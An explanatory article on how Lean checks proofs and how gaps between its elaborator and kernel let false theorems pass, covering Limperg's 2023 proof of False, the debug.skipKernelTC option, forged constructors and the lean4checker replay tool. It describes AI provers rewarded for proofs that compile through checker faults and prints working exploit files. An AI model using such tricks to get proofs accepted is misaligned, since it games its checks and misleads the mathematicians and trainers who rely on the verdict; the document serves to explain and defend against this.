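# Gaps between Lean's elaborator and kernel exploited by machine-generated proofs

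## How Lean checks a proof, and why compiling is not the same as being checked

Lean is a programming language and proof assistant. People write definitions, theorems and proofs in it, and the software checks each proof against the rules of its logic. Leo de Moura introduced it in 2013 while at Microsoft, and it is now the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians. Its main library, mathlib, holds nearly 300,000 theorems in 2.5 million lines of code, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). AI systems now write much of the new Lean code. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, announced in September 2026, is 13 million lines long, about five times the size of mathlib, and took 11 days to generate.

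Nobody will read those lines one by one. A mathematician trusts such a proof because Lean accepted it, and companies that train AI provers reward them when Lean accepts their proofs. Two parts of Lean are involved. The elaborator turns source text into complete formal terms, and the kernel, a much smaller program, checks whether a term proves the statement attached to it. Only the kernel's check counts as mathematical verification, but most of what a user sees (error messages, build results, the mark beside a finished theorem) comes from the front end, the far larger body of code around the kernel. The front end can report success when the kernel has not accepted the proof.

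### One small theorem, step by step

Take a file with a single line in it:

```
theorem tiny : 1 + 0 = 1 := Eq.refl _
```

The statement is between the colon and the `:=`, and the proof comes after the `:=`. Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof as a term of that type, so checking a proof means checking that a term has the right type. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) compare the term to a certificate in cryptography, because anyone may produce it by any means and a small checker then checks whether it is valid. Here the certificate is `Eq.refl`, which proves that a thing equals itself, and the underscore tells Lean to infer which thing.

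First the parser turns the characters into a syntax tree. It can parse `+` and `=` only because Lean's own library declares them. The *Interacting with Lean* chapter of the standard tutorial, *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, gives the declarations as `infixl:65 " + " => HAdd.hAdd` and `infix:50 " = " => Eq`. The numbers give binding strength. 65 is higher, so the parser groups the line as `(1 + 0) = 1`. Any user can declare notation this way, and it takes effect from the next command on.

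The elaborator now has to fill in what the text leaves open. The text doesn't specify what kind of number 1 is, so a default rule makes all three numerals natural numbers, the type `Nat`. It also doesn't specify which addition `+` stands for, so the elaborator searches for a type-class instance, a registered record that supplies an operation for a particular type. The instance for `Nat` supplies ordinary addition. The choice of instance can change the result. An example in Theorem Proving in Lean 4's *Type Classes* defines a function that doubles a number by "adding" it to itself, using whatever record the caller provides. Doubling 10 gives 20 if the record contains addition, but 100 if it contains multiplication instead.

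Once the elaborator has filled everything in, the statement looks roughly like this:

```
@Eq Nat
  (@HAdd.hAdd Nat Nat Nat (@instHAdd Nat instAddNat)
    (@OfNat.ofNat Nat 1 (instOfNatNat 1))
    (@OfNat.ofNat Nat 0 (instOfNatNat 0)))
  (@OfNat.ofNat Nat 1 (instOfNatNat 1))
```

This expression, and not the text `1 + 0 = 1`, is what the kernel will check.

The proof goes through the elaborator too. Kyle Miller explained the same steps for `2 + 3 = 5` in reply to Pocock (2023), in *Eq.refl synthesised terms*, a thread on Lean's public chat. The elaborator replaces the underscore with an unknown, `?m`, so the proof so far has the type `?m = ?m`. It matches this type against the statement, which requires `?m` to be `1 + 0` on the left and `1` on the right. It uses the left side to set `?m` to `1 + 0`, then computes `1 + 0` and `1` and finds that they are the same. The finished proof term is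 `@Eq.refl Nat (1 + 0)`.

Lean then calls the kernel with a declaration, which for a theorem consists of a name, a statement and a proof term. (Definitions, axioms and new types are also declarations.) As *Type Checking in Lean 4* explains, the kernel first confirms that the name is new, that the statement is a type, and that it contains no loose variables. Then it works out the type of the proof term itself. For `@Eq.refl Nat (1 + 0)` that type is `1 + 0 = 1 + 0`, while the declared statement is `1 + 0 = 1`. The kernel checks whether the two are equal by definition, meaning that unfolding and computing turns one into the other. Addition on the natural numbers has `n + 0 = n` as its base case, so `1 + 0` reduces to `1` and the kernel accepts the proof. (In practice, Lean 4's kernel has a faster built-in routine for this arithmetic.) If a bug in the elaborator had sent the same term as a proof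 of `1 + 0 = 2`, this comparison would have failed.

After that, Lean adds `tiny` to the environment, its table of all declarations so far. Later proofs can cite the theorem by name, and the kernel takes its statement from the table without rechecking the proof. When Lean reaches the end of the file, it writes the new declarations to an .olean file, a binary file with the same layout as Lean's working memory. Another file that imports this one loads the .olean directly, without running the kernel on its contents.

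### A small kernel inside a large program

The elaborator does most of the difficult work, including solving for unknowns, searching for instances and running the user's automation. It also rewrites every recursive definition into a primitive form that guarantees termination, because the kernel's language has no recursive definitions. The kernel does none of this. A bug in the elaborator usually produces a term of the wrong type, which the kernel rejects, so the user isn't led to believe something false. Under this design, which logicians call the de Bruijn criterion, one can believe a proof by relying on the small program that checks it, regardless of how the software found it.

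The argument is good, but it depends on a correct kernel. Carneiro (2024) notes in *Lean4Lean* that users reported no soundness bugs in the release history of Lean 3. A soundness bug is a fault that lets a kernel accept a proof of a false statement. For Lean 4, the developers rewrote nearly everything in Lean itself. They kept the kernel in C++ but extended it, partly for speed, and introduced some soundness bugs. In response, Carneiro wrote a second, independent checker.

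The argument also applies only to proofs, not to the statements they prove. The kernel receives a term, not the source text, so nothing after the elaborator checks whether the long expression above faithfully represents `1 + 0 = 1`. A mistranslation, whether from a bug or a trick, does not cause the kernel to reject the proof.

Metaprograms are pieces of Lean code that run during compilation. They include tactics, the commands such as `simp` and `decide` that build proofs, and users often write their own. Nobody needs to trust a metaprogram that only produces terms, because the kernel will check those terms. But metaprograms run in the same process as the rest of Lean. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Elaboration and Compilation*, the code that elaborates a command can perform arbitrary input and output and can change the environment. It also writes to the message log, where errors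 and warnings collect, so a metaprogram can influence whether warnings appear.

The environment is an ordinary Lean data structure, as Henrik Böving explained in answer to Murrills's *What is the kernel, really?* (2023), and the kernel is a C++ routine that works on it. Lean's normal routes for adding a declaration all call that routine. A metaprogram that adds a declaration to the environment another way skips the call, and the .olean file then stores the unchecked declaration with the others. Lean's developers know this and provide a separate tool, lean4checker, that sends stored declarations through the kernel again.

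### What a clean build, a check mark and an axiom report establish

Most users never go that far. They look for the blue double check marks that the editor shows beside a finished theorem. In the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, Lean's developers explain that the marks mean Lean has elaborated the statement, using the notation and instances in force at that point, and the kernel has accepted a proof of it from the definitions, theorems and axioms in the file and its imports. This protects against unfinished proofs, an explicit gap in the theorem at hand, and unintentional bugs in tactics. Building the file with `lake build`, Lean's build command, gives the same guarantee if it finishes without errors or warnings.

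The proviso about warnings matters because of `sorry`, the keyword people write where a proof is still missing. Lean will process this line:

```
theorem wrong : 1 + 0 = 2 := sorry
```

Lean fills the hole with `sorryAx`, an axiom that yields a proof of any statement. The types then match, so the kernel accepts the declaration. The warning that the declaration uses `sorry` comes from the front end. A second theorem that cites `wrong` but contains no `sorry` of its own still gets the usual double check marks, because they cover only that theorem's own proof, not the results it depends on.

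The command `#print axioms`, followed by a theorem's name, closes this hole by listing every axiom the theorem depends on, directly or through other theorems. `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound` are the standard axioms of Lean's logic and are harmless. If `sorryAx` appears, the proof of the theorem or of something it depends on is incomplete. A name containing `_native` means that compiled code did part of the computation and the kernel accepted the result without checking it. Any other name is an axiom that somebody added, and the theorem is only as reliable as that axiom. But the command reads the declarations in the environment without rechecking them. Its report is therefore reliable only if the imported libraries were written honestly, and it offers no protection against a metaprogram that has added a theorem without having the kernel check it.

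Some AI-generated proofs compile but fail an axiom check. In *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, Vamshi and Yang (2026) examined the axioms behind every proof that compiled. On PutnamBench, a set of competition problems, the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B produced proofs that compiled and passed a scan for the word `sorry` but still depended on `sorryAx`. With plain sampling, Vamshi and Yang discarded 4 such proofs at 32 attempts per problem and 8 at 128. With a tree search added, they discarded 11 and 19. They do not attribute the higher counts to the search. Even a few invalid proofs can change a ranking, since the best result they report on the benchmark at 32 attempts, from a different model, is 26 problems out of 659.

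### Honest proofs, malicious proofs and the reward for an accepted one

The Lean Language Reference distinguishes honest proofs from malicious ones, which need more checking. An honest proof comes from an author who wants it to be valid. The proof and the author's tactics may contain mistakes, but there is no code whose only purpose is to get around the system. A malicious proof comes with code designed to mislead the user, exploit bugs or compromise the machine. Lean's developers put unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious category, and they recommend that anyone who suspects malice always use comparator, a tool that checks a submission against a trusted statement. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which tests AI models on conjectures in Lean, makes the same assumption and accepts a proof only if it passes comparator.

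Calling a language model's output "malicious" need not imply that the model means to deceive, because its training can reward exploiting a fault in the checker. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) describes the basic reward, in which the model gets 1 if its proof of a given statement passes the Lean verifier and 0 if it does not. The paper builds on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model makes several attempts at the same theorem. Training then makes each attempt more or less likely in proportion to its advantage, $\hat{A}_i = (r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r))/\mathrm{std}(r)$, where $r_i$ is the reward of attempt $i$. If a theorem is too hard for the model and all eight of its attempts fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing. But if seven fail and one passes because of a fault in the checking software,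 that attempt has an advantage of about +2.6 and the others about −0.4. Training then pushes the model firmly towards whatever that attempt did, exactly as it would if the proof were valid. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) gives −1 for a failure instead of 0, and *PhysProver* (2026) gives 0 to any proof whose text contains `sorry`, `admit` or `apply?`, as a precaution against reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing the task. In his slides *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*, de Moura predicts that reinforcement learning agents "will exploit every shortcut".

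### Two kinds of gap

The relevant shortcuts fall into two groups. In the first, the kernel never checked the theorem. A metaprogram may have added it directly to the environment, or Lean may have failed to create the declaration while the front end reported no problem. In the second, the kernel correctly checked a different statement from the one the reader has in mind.

In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, an audit of five widely used collections of Lean problems, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) make much the same distinction between proofs that appear to be accepted without proper kernel verification and formal statements that fail to express the intended problem. Most of the statement faults they describe are innocent mistakes, such as a missing hypothesis or subtraction on natural numbers, where Lean makes 2 − 3 equal to 0. Their automatic checkers raised 4,833 warnings, and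 in 398 cases they obtained a machine-checked certificate that something was wrong. Those faults are present before any prover attempts the problem, but a submission can also make a correct statement express a different problem by changing what its symbols mean.

One line is enough. The tutorial chapter in Theorem Proving in Lean 4 that declares `+` also contains this, as a lesson in how the parser prefers longer matches:

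```
notation:65 a " + " b:66 " + " c:66 => a + b - c
```

From then on, `1 + 2 + 3` evaluates to 0, and a theorem that reads `1 + 2 + 3 = 0` has a valid proof. The proof uses no `sorry` and no extra axiom, and the kernel correctly accepts it because the term it receives is about 1 + 2 − 3. Running the kernel on the theorem again would give the same result. To catch the trick, someone has to compare the elaborated statement with one from a source they trust.

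## The 2023 proof of False: declarations that never reach the kernel

Redefining a plus sign changes what the kernel checks, but a metaprogram can also bypass the kernel altogether. On 23 September 2023, Jannis Limperg, who writes proof automation for Lean, posted a short file that gets Lean to accept a proof of `False`. He shared it in *PSA about trusting Lean proofs*, a thread on Lean's public chat (Limperg, 2023). `False` is the proposition with no proof, and every other statement would follow from a proof of it in a single step. Limperg had shown the trick a day earlier to Floris van Doorn, a longtime Lean developer, who was surprised by it, so Limperg thought it might not be widely known.

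### How the file works

Lightly rearranged, with comments added, the file reads:

```
import Lean
open Lean

elab "add_false" : command => do      -- define a new command
  modifyEnv fun env =>                -- that edits the environment
    let bogus := ConstantInfo.thmInfo {
      name := `falso
      levelParams := []
      type := .const ``False []       -- the statement
      value := .const ``False [] }    -- the supposed proof
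    { env with constants := env.constants.insert `falso bogus }

add_false                             -- run the command

example : False := falso              -- use the result
```

The `elab` line creates a command called `add_false`, and the code below it runs whenever Lean processes that command in a file. The code calls `modifyEnv` to replace the current environment with one whose table of declarations has an extra entry, named `falso` and labeled as a theorem.

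The entry gives `False` as both its statement and its proof, but `False` is a proposition, not a proof of itself. The kernel would have rejected it immediately. When the Lean developer Morrison sent the entry to the kernel the next day, the error message gave the type of `falso` as `Prop`, the type of all propositions, where the kernel expected `False`. But Limperg's file never sends the entry to the kernel, because `add_false` only writes it to the table.

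The kernel does run on the last line. It finds the type of the term `falso` by looking the name up in the table, which gives `False`. This matches the declared statement, so the kernel accepts the proof. Lean's documentation of the environment describes the table as holding declarations that the kernel has already checked. The procedure depends on that being true, but in September 2023 any metaprogram could add a declaration that the kernel had not checked.

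Eleven minutes after Limperg's post, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, used `falso` to prove a theorem `foo : False` and ran `#print axioms foo`. Lean reported that `foo` does not depend on any axioms. This is literally correct, because the table lists `falso` as a theorem, not an axiom, and its supposed proof mentions only `False`, which rests on no axioms.

Limperg warned that starting Lean with `--trust=0` wouldn't help either. Mario Carneiro, who wrote the Lean4Lean checker, said in the thread that the option does nothing in Lean 4, although Lean's documentation still mentions a trust level above which the kernel assumes that imported declarations are correct.

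Several people tried to catch the trick from inside Lean. Shreyas Srinivas asked whether a command could list everything in the environment that claims to prove `False`. Buzzard pointed out that a cheat could insert some other false statement, and Eric Wieser added that the statement could even be true, with its author simply skipping the proof. Wieser then wrote a command that compares a stored proof with its statement, and it rejected `falso`. Kyle Miller made a stricter version but found a way past that too, using declarations that refer to one another in a circle. Carneiro raised the more basic objection that a Lean file can change what `def` or `#print axioms` means, so if the author is hostile, nothing Lean prints in the same session is good evidence.

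The damage extends beyond pure mathematics to programs. Lean lets a program read an array entry if the program supplies a proof that the index is in range. Petur Vetle used `falso` to prove that every index is in range for every array, and then wrote a program that reads the entry at index 4 of `#[1, 2, 3]`. The program compiled, even though the array's last index is 2.

### Making the constructor private

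According to Carneiro, the trick would have been impossible in Lean 3 because the environment was an opaque C++ object that Lean code could access only through a fixed set of functions. In Lean 4, as of September 2023, any code could build an environment with any contents.

Lean's developers made this exploit harder within weeks. Lean's release notes for version 4.2.0 (2023), dated 31 October, include a change that made `Environment.mk` and `Environment.add` private. The notation `{ env with ... }` in Limperg's file is shorthand for calling `Environment.mk`, the constructor that builds an environment from its parts, so that line no longer compiles in a user's file. The same release added a safer function, `replay`, which, according to Lean's documentation, sends declarations to the kernel for checking as it adds them.

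A second thread that October dealt with how much protection this gives. MohanadAhmed (2023), in *Arbitrary Metaprograms*, asked how Limperg's file could be possible given a passage in the doctoral thesis of Sebastian Ullrich, one of the main developers of Lean 4. Ullrich had written that Lean's environment follows the LCF approach, named after an early proof assistant. In this design, theorems or environments have an abstract type, so outside code can obtain them only by calling the kernel's functions. If Lean worked this way, no metaprogram could make the environment inconsistent. Carneiro replied that the sentence was incorrect, because the environment had never been an abstract type and making its constructor private only brought it closer to one. He wrote that Lean has no true abstract types and that its type system is not airtight enough for soundness to depend on it.

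Lean's current documentation supports Carneiro. It lists a function, `addDeclCore`, whose `doCheck` argument defaults to `true`. A metaprogram that passes `false` adds its declaration to the environment without a type check. In July 2026 the developers fixed a bug that let a malicious metaprogram make the kernel accept a proof of `False`. According to Lean's release notes for version 4.32.1 (2026), the bug opened no new line of attack, because a metaprogram running in the kernel's process already had "other, blunter, ways" to get a bad proof accepted.

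Wojciech Nawrocki argued in the October thread that Lean doesn't need a sealed environment. Many LCF-style systems discard a proof once they have checked it, so the abstract type is the only evidence that a check took place. Lean keeps the full proof term, and a separate program can check it later. Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, takes the opposite view in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026). He argues that an abstract type can secure the kernel from the rest of the program and that stored proofs are a needless burden. He knows of no case in which an independent checker caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed.

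That is a fair challenge to second kernels, but it doesn't apply to Limperg's example, where the bad theorem never went through a kernel. The stored proof is useful there because checking it with even the same kernel exposes the fraud. Paulson's design would have stopped `add_false` earlier, provided that the surrounding language offers no way around its own types. Carneiro thought some versions of ML, the language Robin Milner designed for this purpose, might meet that condition, though usually not the ones people use in practice.

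### The option that turns the kernel off

Limperg had to edit the table by hand. Since version 4.10.0, released on 31 July 2024, Lean has had an option that skips the kernel on request:

```
set_option debug.skipKernelTC true
```

The "TC" in `debug.skipKernelTC` stands for type checking. With the option on, Lean parses the file, elaborates it and runs the tactics as usual, but adds each finished declaration to the environment without a kernel check. In Lean's source code from around that release, `addDecl`, the function that adds declarations, called `addDeclWithoutChecking` if the option was on and the version that checks if it was off. Lean's documentation still describes `addDecl` as respecting the option.

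The option exists to save time, because a tactic can finish quickly and leave behind a term that takes the kernel a long time to check. Buzzard (2024), in *slow typechecking*, reported proofs that ran fast but left the kernel spending 27.6 seconds on one declaration and 10.7 on another. Carneiro replied that an upcoming debug option would help to tell whether the kernel or the elaborator was taking the time, and Ullrich remarked that Lean's profiler already showed this. RexWang (2025), in *Lean 4.22.0 performance regression with kernel type checking*, described a proof that had taken seconds in older versions and now took about 84. Thomas Zhu had noted that it would finish at once with `debug.skipKernelTC`, but that the option can produce false positives and people should avoid it in practice.

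Lean's announcement of version 4.10.0 recommends the option for large refactorings, where someone edits a long file many times and doesn't want to wait for the kernel after each change. It also warns that the option makes Lean unsound, since a buggy tactic could produce an invalid term without causing an error, and that users must remember to turn it off. Lean's release notes for the same version (2024) give a similar warning.

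The announcement also introduced a second time-saving option, `debug.byAsSorry`, which replaces every tactic proof with `sorry`, so the tactics never run. Each skipped proof leaves an axiom in the environment and a warning in the build. This makes the option much safer for anyone who later reads the file than `debug.skipKernelTC`, which leaves neither.

The elaborator still does its own type checking with the option on, so a line such as `theorem wrong : 1 + 0 = 2 := Eq.refl _` produces an error even with the kernel off. A false theorem gets in only if some code constructs a bad term and passes it on as finished. A faulty tactic might do this by accident, and a metaprogram can do it deliberately by building Limperg's `falso` and passing it to `addDecl`, which stores it unchecked with the option on. The private constructor doesn't prevent this, because `addDecl` is the official route.

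The usual output does not show that the kernel never checked the theorem. The build succeeds because only the kernel would have reported an error. No warning appears because the proof contains no `sorryAx`. The stored theorem has no field to record whether the kernel checked it, so the axiom report treats it like any other theorem.

*What “Lean-Verified” Means, and What It Does Not* (Sonny, 2026) demonstrates the result in a recent version, Lean 4.34.1. Sonny built a set of tiny files and ran several checks on each. Four of them bear on the kernel option. "Replay" here means sending the stored declarations through Lean's own kernel again. Nanoda is a separately written checker in Rust, which Sonny set to allow only Lean's three standard axioms.

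| File | Build | Axiom report | Replay | nanoda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 + 2 = 4, ordinary proof | passes | no axioms | accepts | accepts |
| 2 + 2 = 5, from an invented axiom | passes | lists the axiom | accepts | refuses the axiom |
| 2 + 2 = 5, by `sorry` | passes with a warning | lists `sorryAx` | accepts | refuses the axiom |
| 2 + 2 = 5, kernel check off | passes | no axioms | rejects | crashes with an error |

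Sonny is a pseudonym, but the last row matches what Lean's documentation says about the option. Replay accepts the cases in the two middle rows because the kernel allows axiom declarations and theorems that follow from them. Someone who replays a proof therefore still needs to read the axiom report.

The Lean Language Reference gives `debug.skipKernelTC` as its example of code that serves only to circumvent the system, so a finished proof that relies on it doesn't count as honest. Searching the source text for the option's name will find the obvious cases but miss a metaprogram that calls `addDeclCore` with `doCheck` set to `false`.

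### A proof assistant or a proof checker

Everyone in Limperg's thread agreed that the trick worked. The argument was about whether Lean was at fault.

Arthur Adjedj argued that since Lean doesn't let users make badly typed terms, it shouldn't let them make a badly typed environment either. He wanted `addDecl`, which at that time always called the kernel, to be the only way to add declarations. He added that the same access would let someone delete core declarations and break everything built on them. Adam Topaz, a mathematician who used Lean in teaching, opposed closing off the environment because he liked that Lean 4 gives the user control over everything. His one exception was that users shouldn't be able to add a proof of `False`, and Adjedj replied that his proposal was the way to prevent that. Wieser saw a practical reason to keep an unchecked route, which lets a program save an environment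 and reload it without rechecking every declaration.

Carneiro had known about the exploit for some time but hadn't wanted to make a big deal of it, since he considered it inherent in Lean 4's architecture. He saw systems like Lean as compilers for proofs, which translate convenient high-level code into low-level proofs that a small checker should then verify in a separate process. "Lean is not a proof checker, it is a proof assistant," he wrote. In his view, Lean checks proofs along the way as a convenience, to give the author useful error messages. He did not regard the example as a soundness bug, because the metaprogram avoids the check without affecting the logic.

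Carneiro is right on the narrow question, because the kernel never accepted `falso`. It did accept the `example` at the end of the file, but only because someone had falsified the table the kernel relies on.

Vetle thought that anyone who trusts Lean should be able to trust a proof that Lean reports as valid, and that checking this should only require compiling the file and running `#print axioms`. He wasn't worried about an adversary. Carneiro answered that nobody bypasses the kernel by accident, since it takes a low-level function that people don't use in practice, or some way of breaking the type system. Wieser had been less sure at the start of the thread, because Lean has many pieces of code that generate declarations automatically, and a badly written one might add them without calling the kernel even if its author meant well.

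Srinivas argued that a deliberate exploit deep in a project's dependencies would look like an ordinary bug to the person building on them. It would also be hard to find, because a proof doesn't run and so never crashes or gives wrong output, as a faulty program eventually does. He also asked how a conference reviewer should deal with a large Lean proof from anonymous authors. Carneiro said that people should throw out a library containing an exploit, as they would one containing malware, and that a checker would identify the bad module. Jireh Loreaux objected that this was hypothetical, since no Lean project had hundreds of dependencies and nobody had any evidence of malicious authors. Srinivas replied that users of other programming languages had already learned about attacks through dependencies, and that the Lean community needn't wait to learn the same lesson.

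Ullrich and de Moura proposed a remedy without taking a side on whether to call the problem a defect. Ullrich wrote that running metaprograms in the same process as the system is "inherently problematic for absolute soundness" and that external checkers are the best defence. He suggested a small Lean program that would load the .olean files and send every declaration through the kernel without running any metaprograms. De Moura then set out a plan to build such a checker first, then support a documented export format, and finally produce a Lean 4 version of Chris Bailey's Rust checker. When Joachim Breitner, another Lean developer, observed that code with free access to the machine could in theory replace the kernel itself, de Moura said that this was why his team promoted external checkers. Morrison released the first of these tools, lean4checker, three days after Limperg's post.

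Except for Adjedj and Topaz, the two camps wanted much the same software but differed over how much an ordinary user has to know. Peiran Wu hadn't realised until he read the thread that a proof assistant and a proof checker were different things, and he doubted that he was alone. He planned to tell his study group that "if your code compiles" and "if someone else's code you found on GitHub compiles" are different situations. Vetle's request for a simple procedure took longer to meet. Geoffrey Irving had suggested a standard `lake check` command during the 2023 discussion, and a command with that name arrived three years later, in Lean 4.35.0. It exports a project and rechecks it inside a sandbox, and a stricter mode runs four additional kernels (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). Users still have to know about the command and run it as a separate step.

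Carneiro's argument also depended on who writes the proofs. Limperg thought the most realistic danger was academic fraud, in which a scientist hides the trick inside an impressive-looking tactic. Buzzard doubted even that, because mathematicians have no motive to cheat when anyone can easily catch them with a checker. But he wrote that it would be interesting "when the LLMs manage to discover that they can do this" and start winning gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad because of it. He thought that external checking could deal with this too.

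Breitner wrote in *Riemann con leche* (December 2026) that he had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless someone had explicitly asked it to. That is reassuring about agents that might deliberately cheat, but less so about a prover rewarded in training for whatever compiles. The advice to readers has changed in any case. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on the blog of the Lean project Buzzard founded, tells mathematicians to run tests on AI-generated Lean code before they believe it. OpenAI had released 722 mathematics papers the month before, about 45% of them with some Lean code, and nobody had yet run those tests on them systematically.

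## lean4checker: sending every declaration through the kernel again

Seventeen hours after Limperg's post, Kim Morrison had a working prototype of the small program Ullrich had suggested, which replays a project's stored declarations through the kernel. Morrison released it as lean4checker on 26 September 2023.

An .olean file contains a list of names and a matching list of entries, as Lean's *Note [Environment Branches]* describes. A theorem's entry includes its statement and its full proof term. A metaprogram can write any entry into these lists, but it can't make a bad proof term have the right type.

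### The procedure

Most of the work happens in `Environment.replay`, the function that Lean's developers added to the standard distribution in version 4.2.0. Lean's documentation gives its inner steps. Together with the loading that lean4checker does first, they amount to this:

```
to check a module:
  load the environment that its imports provide
  remaining := the names of all declarations in its .olean file
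  for each name in remaining: replay(name)
  compare the constructors and recursors set aside
    with the ones the kernel generated

replay(name):
  if name is not in remaining: return
  move name from remaining to pending
  for each name c in its statement or proof: replay(c)
  if it is a constructor or recursor: set it aside
  otherwise: send it to the kernel,
    and stop with an error if the kernel rejects it
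```

Take a module with three declarations:

```
def two : Nat := 1 + 1
theorem two_eq : two = 2 := Eq.refl _
theorem two_symm : 2 = two := two_eq.symm
```

Suppose the loop starts with `two_symm`. Its statement and proof mention `Nat`, `two`, `two_eq` and some library names. `Nat` came with the imports, so it isn't in `remaining` and the procedure skips it. `two` is in `remaining`, so the procedure checks what it depends on, finds only imported names, and sends it to the kernel. `two_eq` mentions `two`, which is now in the new environment, so it goes next. `two_symm` goes last. The order matters because the kernel looks up every name in the environment, and it would have rejected `two_symm` if `two_eq` had not been there yet.

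Replay does not rerun the tactics and commands in the original file. If the file defines a command such as `add_false`, the .olean also contains the command's code, but replay only checks that this code is well typed.

lean4checker isn't the only program that uses the function. Morrison (2024), in *Lean.Replay*, gave this as the reason for keeping it in Lean itself when Carneiro asked why it wasn't in lean4checker, where it might be easier to fix. The REPL, a program through which other software sends commands to Lean, uses it too. So does Aesop, a proof-search tactic that explores many partial proofs, each with its own environment, and has to merge some of them at the end. Limperg explained that replaying the declarations seemed safer than simply copying them across.

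### The error for `falso`

The only name in Limperg's bogus theorem is `False`, which was imported, so replay sends the theorem straight to the kernel. The kernel rejects it because the supposed proof has type `Prop`, while the declared statement is `False`. The output Morrison posted in Limperg's thread reports a "declaration type mismatch".

Every theorem goes through this same check when Lean first adds it by the normal route. Catching the trick required no change to the kernel.

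Morrison tried the prototype on a second bad theorem, `super_false`, and got a different error, `unknown constant 'super_false'`. That theorem's proof cites the theorem itself, a version of the circular trick that Kyle Miller had used to get past the checks people wrote inside Lean. An in-session check looks up `super_false` in the finished table, finds it listed as a proof of `False`, and accepts it. Replay rebuilds the table from the beginning, so `super_false` isn't there yet when the kernel checks its proof, and the kernel can't find the constant the proof refers to. The procedure's two lists keep a circular reference from causing an endless loop, because a name that has already moved to `pending` isn't processed again.

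Replay also catches mistakes by Lean's own developers. The Lean Language Reference lists bugs in Lean's handling of the kernel's state among the things replay protects against, and gives parallel proof processing and imports as possible sources. The kernel takes declarations one after another. The front end works on several at once to save time, so it wraps the kernel's environment in a second structure that can split into branches, according to Lean's documentation. Code outside the kernel keeps the branches consistent, and a bug in that code could let a declaration through unchecked even if nobody was trying to cheat. A replay doesn't need branches, and in July 2026 the developers deprecated the version of `replay` that works on the wrapper in favour of one that works directly on the kernel's environment.

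### The forged constructor

Less than six hours after the release, Henrik Böving read the source code and asked about something that it left out.

The omission concerned inductive types, which people define by listing their constructors, the ways to build their members. `Nat` has two constructors, `zero` and `succ`, while `False` has none, which is why nobody can prove it. From the constructors, the kernel generates a recursor, the rule for induction or case analysis on the type. The environment stores the type, its constructors and its recursor as separate entries, but the kernel has no operation for adding a constructor separately. It takes the definition of the whole type and produces the rest. So the first lean4checker submitted the type, let the kernel generate the constructors and recursors, and ignored the stored ones.

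Böving's question was whether someone could insert a constructor or recursor of their own without the kernel noticing. Ten minutes later Carneiro had a file that did it. Its structure is the same as Limperg's, but the entry is a constructor instead of a theorem. Rearranged and with comments, the entry reads:

```
ConstantInfo.ctorInfo {
  name := `false              -- a new name, in lower case
  induct := ``False           -- claims to belong to the type False
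  type := .const ``False []   -- and to produce a proof of it
  numFields := 0              -- from no ingredients at all
  numParams := 0
  cidx := 0                   -- as the type's first constructor
  levelParams := []
  isUnsafe := false }
```

lean4checker passed the file. Carneiro first thought that this was of no practical use, because a theorem in the same file that relied on `false` would fail. The replay had dropped the forged constructor, so the kernel couldn't find it. (The `example` at the end of his file did no harm to the cheat, since Lean doesn't store examples.) Morrison saw that the trouble came with the next file. Suppose file A contains the forged constructor and nothing that uses it, while file B imports A and uses the constructor to prove `False`. The checker passes A, because it drops the only bad entry. When it checks B, it starts from the environment that A provides,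 exactly as stored, with the forged constructor in it. The kernel finds `false` in the table and accepts the theorem.

Morrison changed the tool twice that morning. The first change, less than an hour after Böving's question, let it rebuild the whole environment from scratch instead of starting from the imports. The forged constructor then disappears from A before the tool checks B, and the theorem in B fails. The second change, 49 minutes later, lets the tool catch the forgery in A itself. After the kernel has built all the inductive types, lean4checker now compares every stored constructor and recursor with the one the kernel generated, and reports an error unless they are identical. `False` has no constructors, so the kernel generates nothing to match the forged `false`, and the check fails.

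| Version of lean4checker | File A, with the forged constructor | File B, which uses it to prove `False` |
|---|---|---|
| As released | passes | passes |
| Rebuilding the imports too | passes | fails |
| Comparing constructors, each file from its imports | fails | passes |

B still passes in the last row because a check of B alone accepts A without checking it. The comparison protects only people who also check A.

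Carneiro thought the problem underlying the loophole was that Lean's environments "are not meant for replay". Lean 3 could export the sequence of changes that had produced an environment, for a checker to repeat. Lean 4 stores only the resulting table, so lean4checker has to work backwards from the entries to the declarations that produced them. The entries for inductive types have many fields that the kernel assumes are consistent with one another, and Carneiro said there were "loads of similar exploits" in them. He also said someone could lie about the types of Lean's built-in quotient operations, which construct a new type by treating some members of an old one as equal, and Morrison's repair still skipped those entries.

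People have since turned such tricks into tests. lean4checker's test suite has a Lean file for each known way of producing an invalid environment, along with the error it should cause. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public site that compares Lean checkers, runs each checker on 97 invalid proofs, including tiny files called `orphan-ctor`, `orphan-rec`, `extra-rec` and `quot-bad-type`. Version 4.35.0 of the official kernel rejects all 97.

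The day after the repair, Morrison knew of no way to get around lean4checker except by tampering with the program itself, and invited people to attack it. The tool had about 200 lines of code beyond the kernel and 60 simple ones in a second file, few enough for a determined reader to go through in an afternoon.

### One module or the whole library

A replay normally starts from a module's imports, so what gets rechecked depends on which modules someone selects. The tool's README, leanprover's *Recheck a compiled Lean olean file using the Lean kernel* (2023), describes three ways to run it. Given one module name, lean4checker replays only that module's declarations and accepts the imports as they are. Given no name, it runs on every .olean file it can find, including those of Lean itself and all the project's dependencies. With `--fresh` and a module name, it starts with an empty environment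 and replays everything the module contains or imports.

Checking every file separately gives nearly the same assurance as `--fresh`. lean4checker checks each module on the assumption that its imports are good, but it checks those imports too, all the way down to files that import nothing. This is faster because the computer can check many modules at the same time, while `--fresh` puts everything into one environment in one thread. Morrison made `--fresh` optional because it was so slow, and warned that running it on mathlib would take a while. But `--fresh` doesn't depend on how Lean loads and combines imported files, and lean4checker's test suite has a separate kind of test for bad environments that need it.

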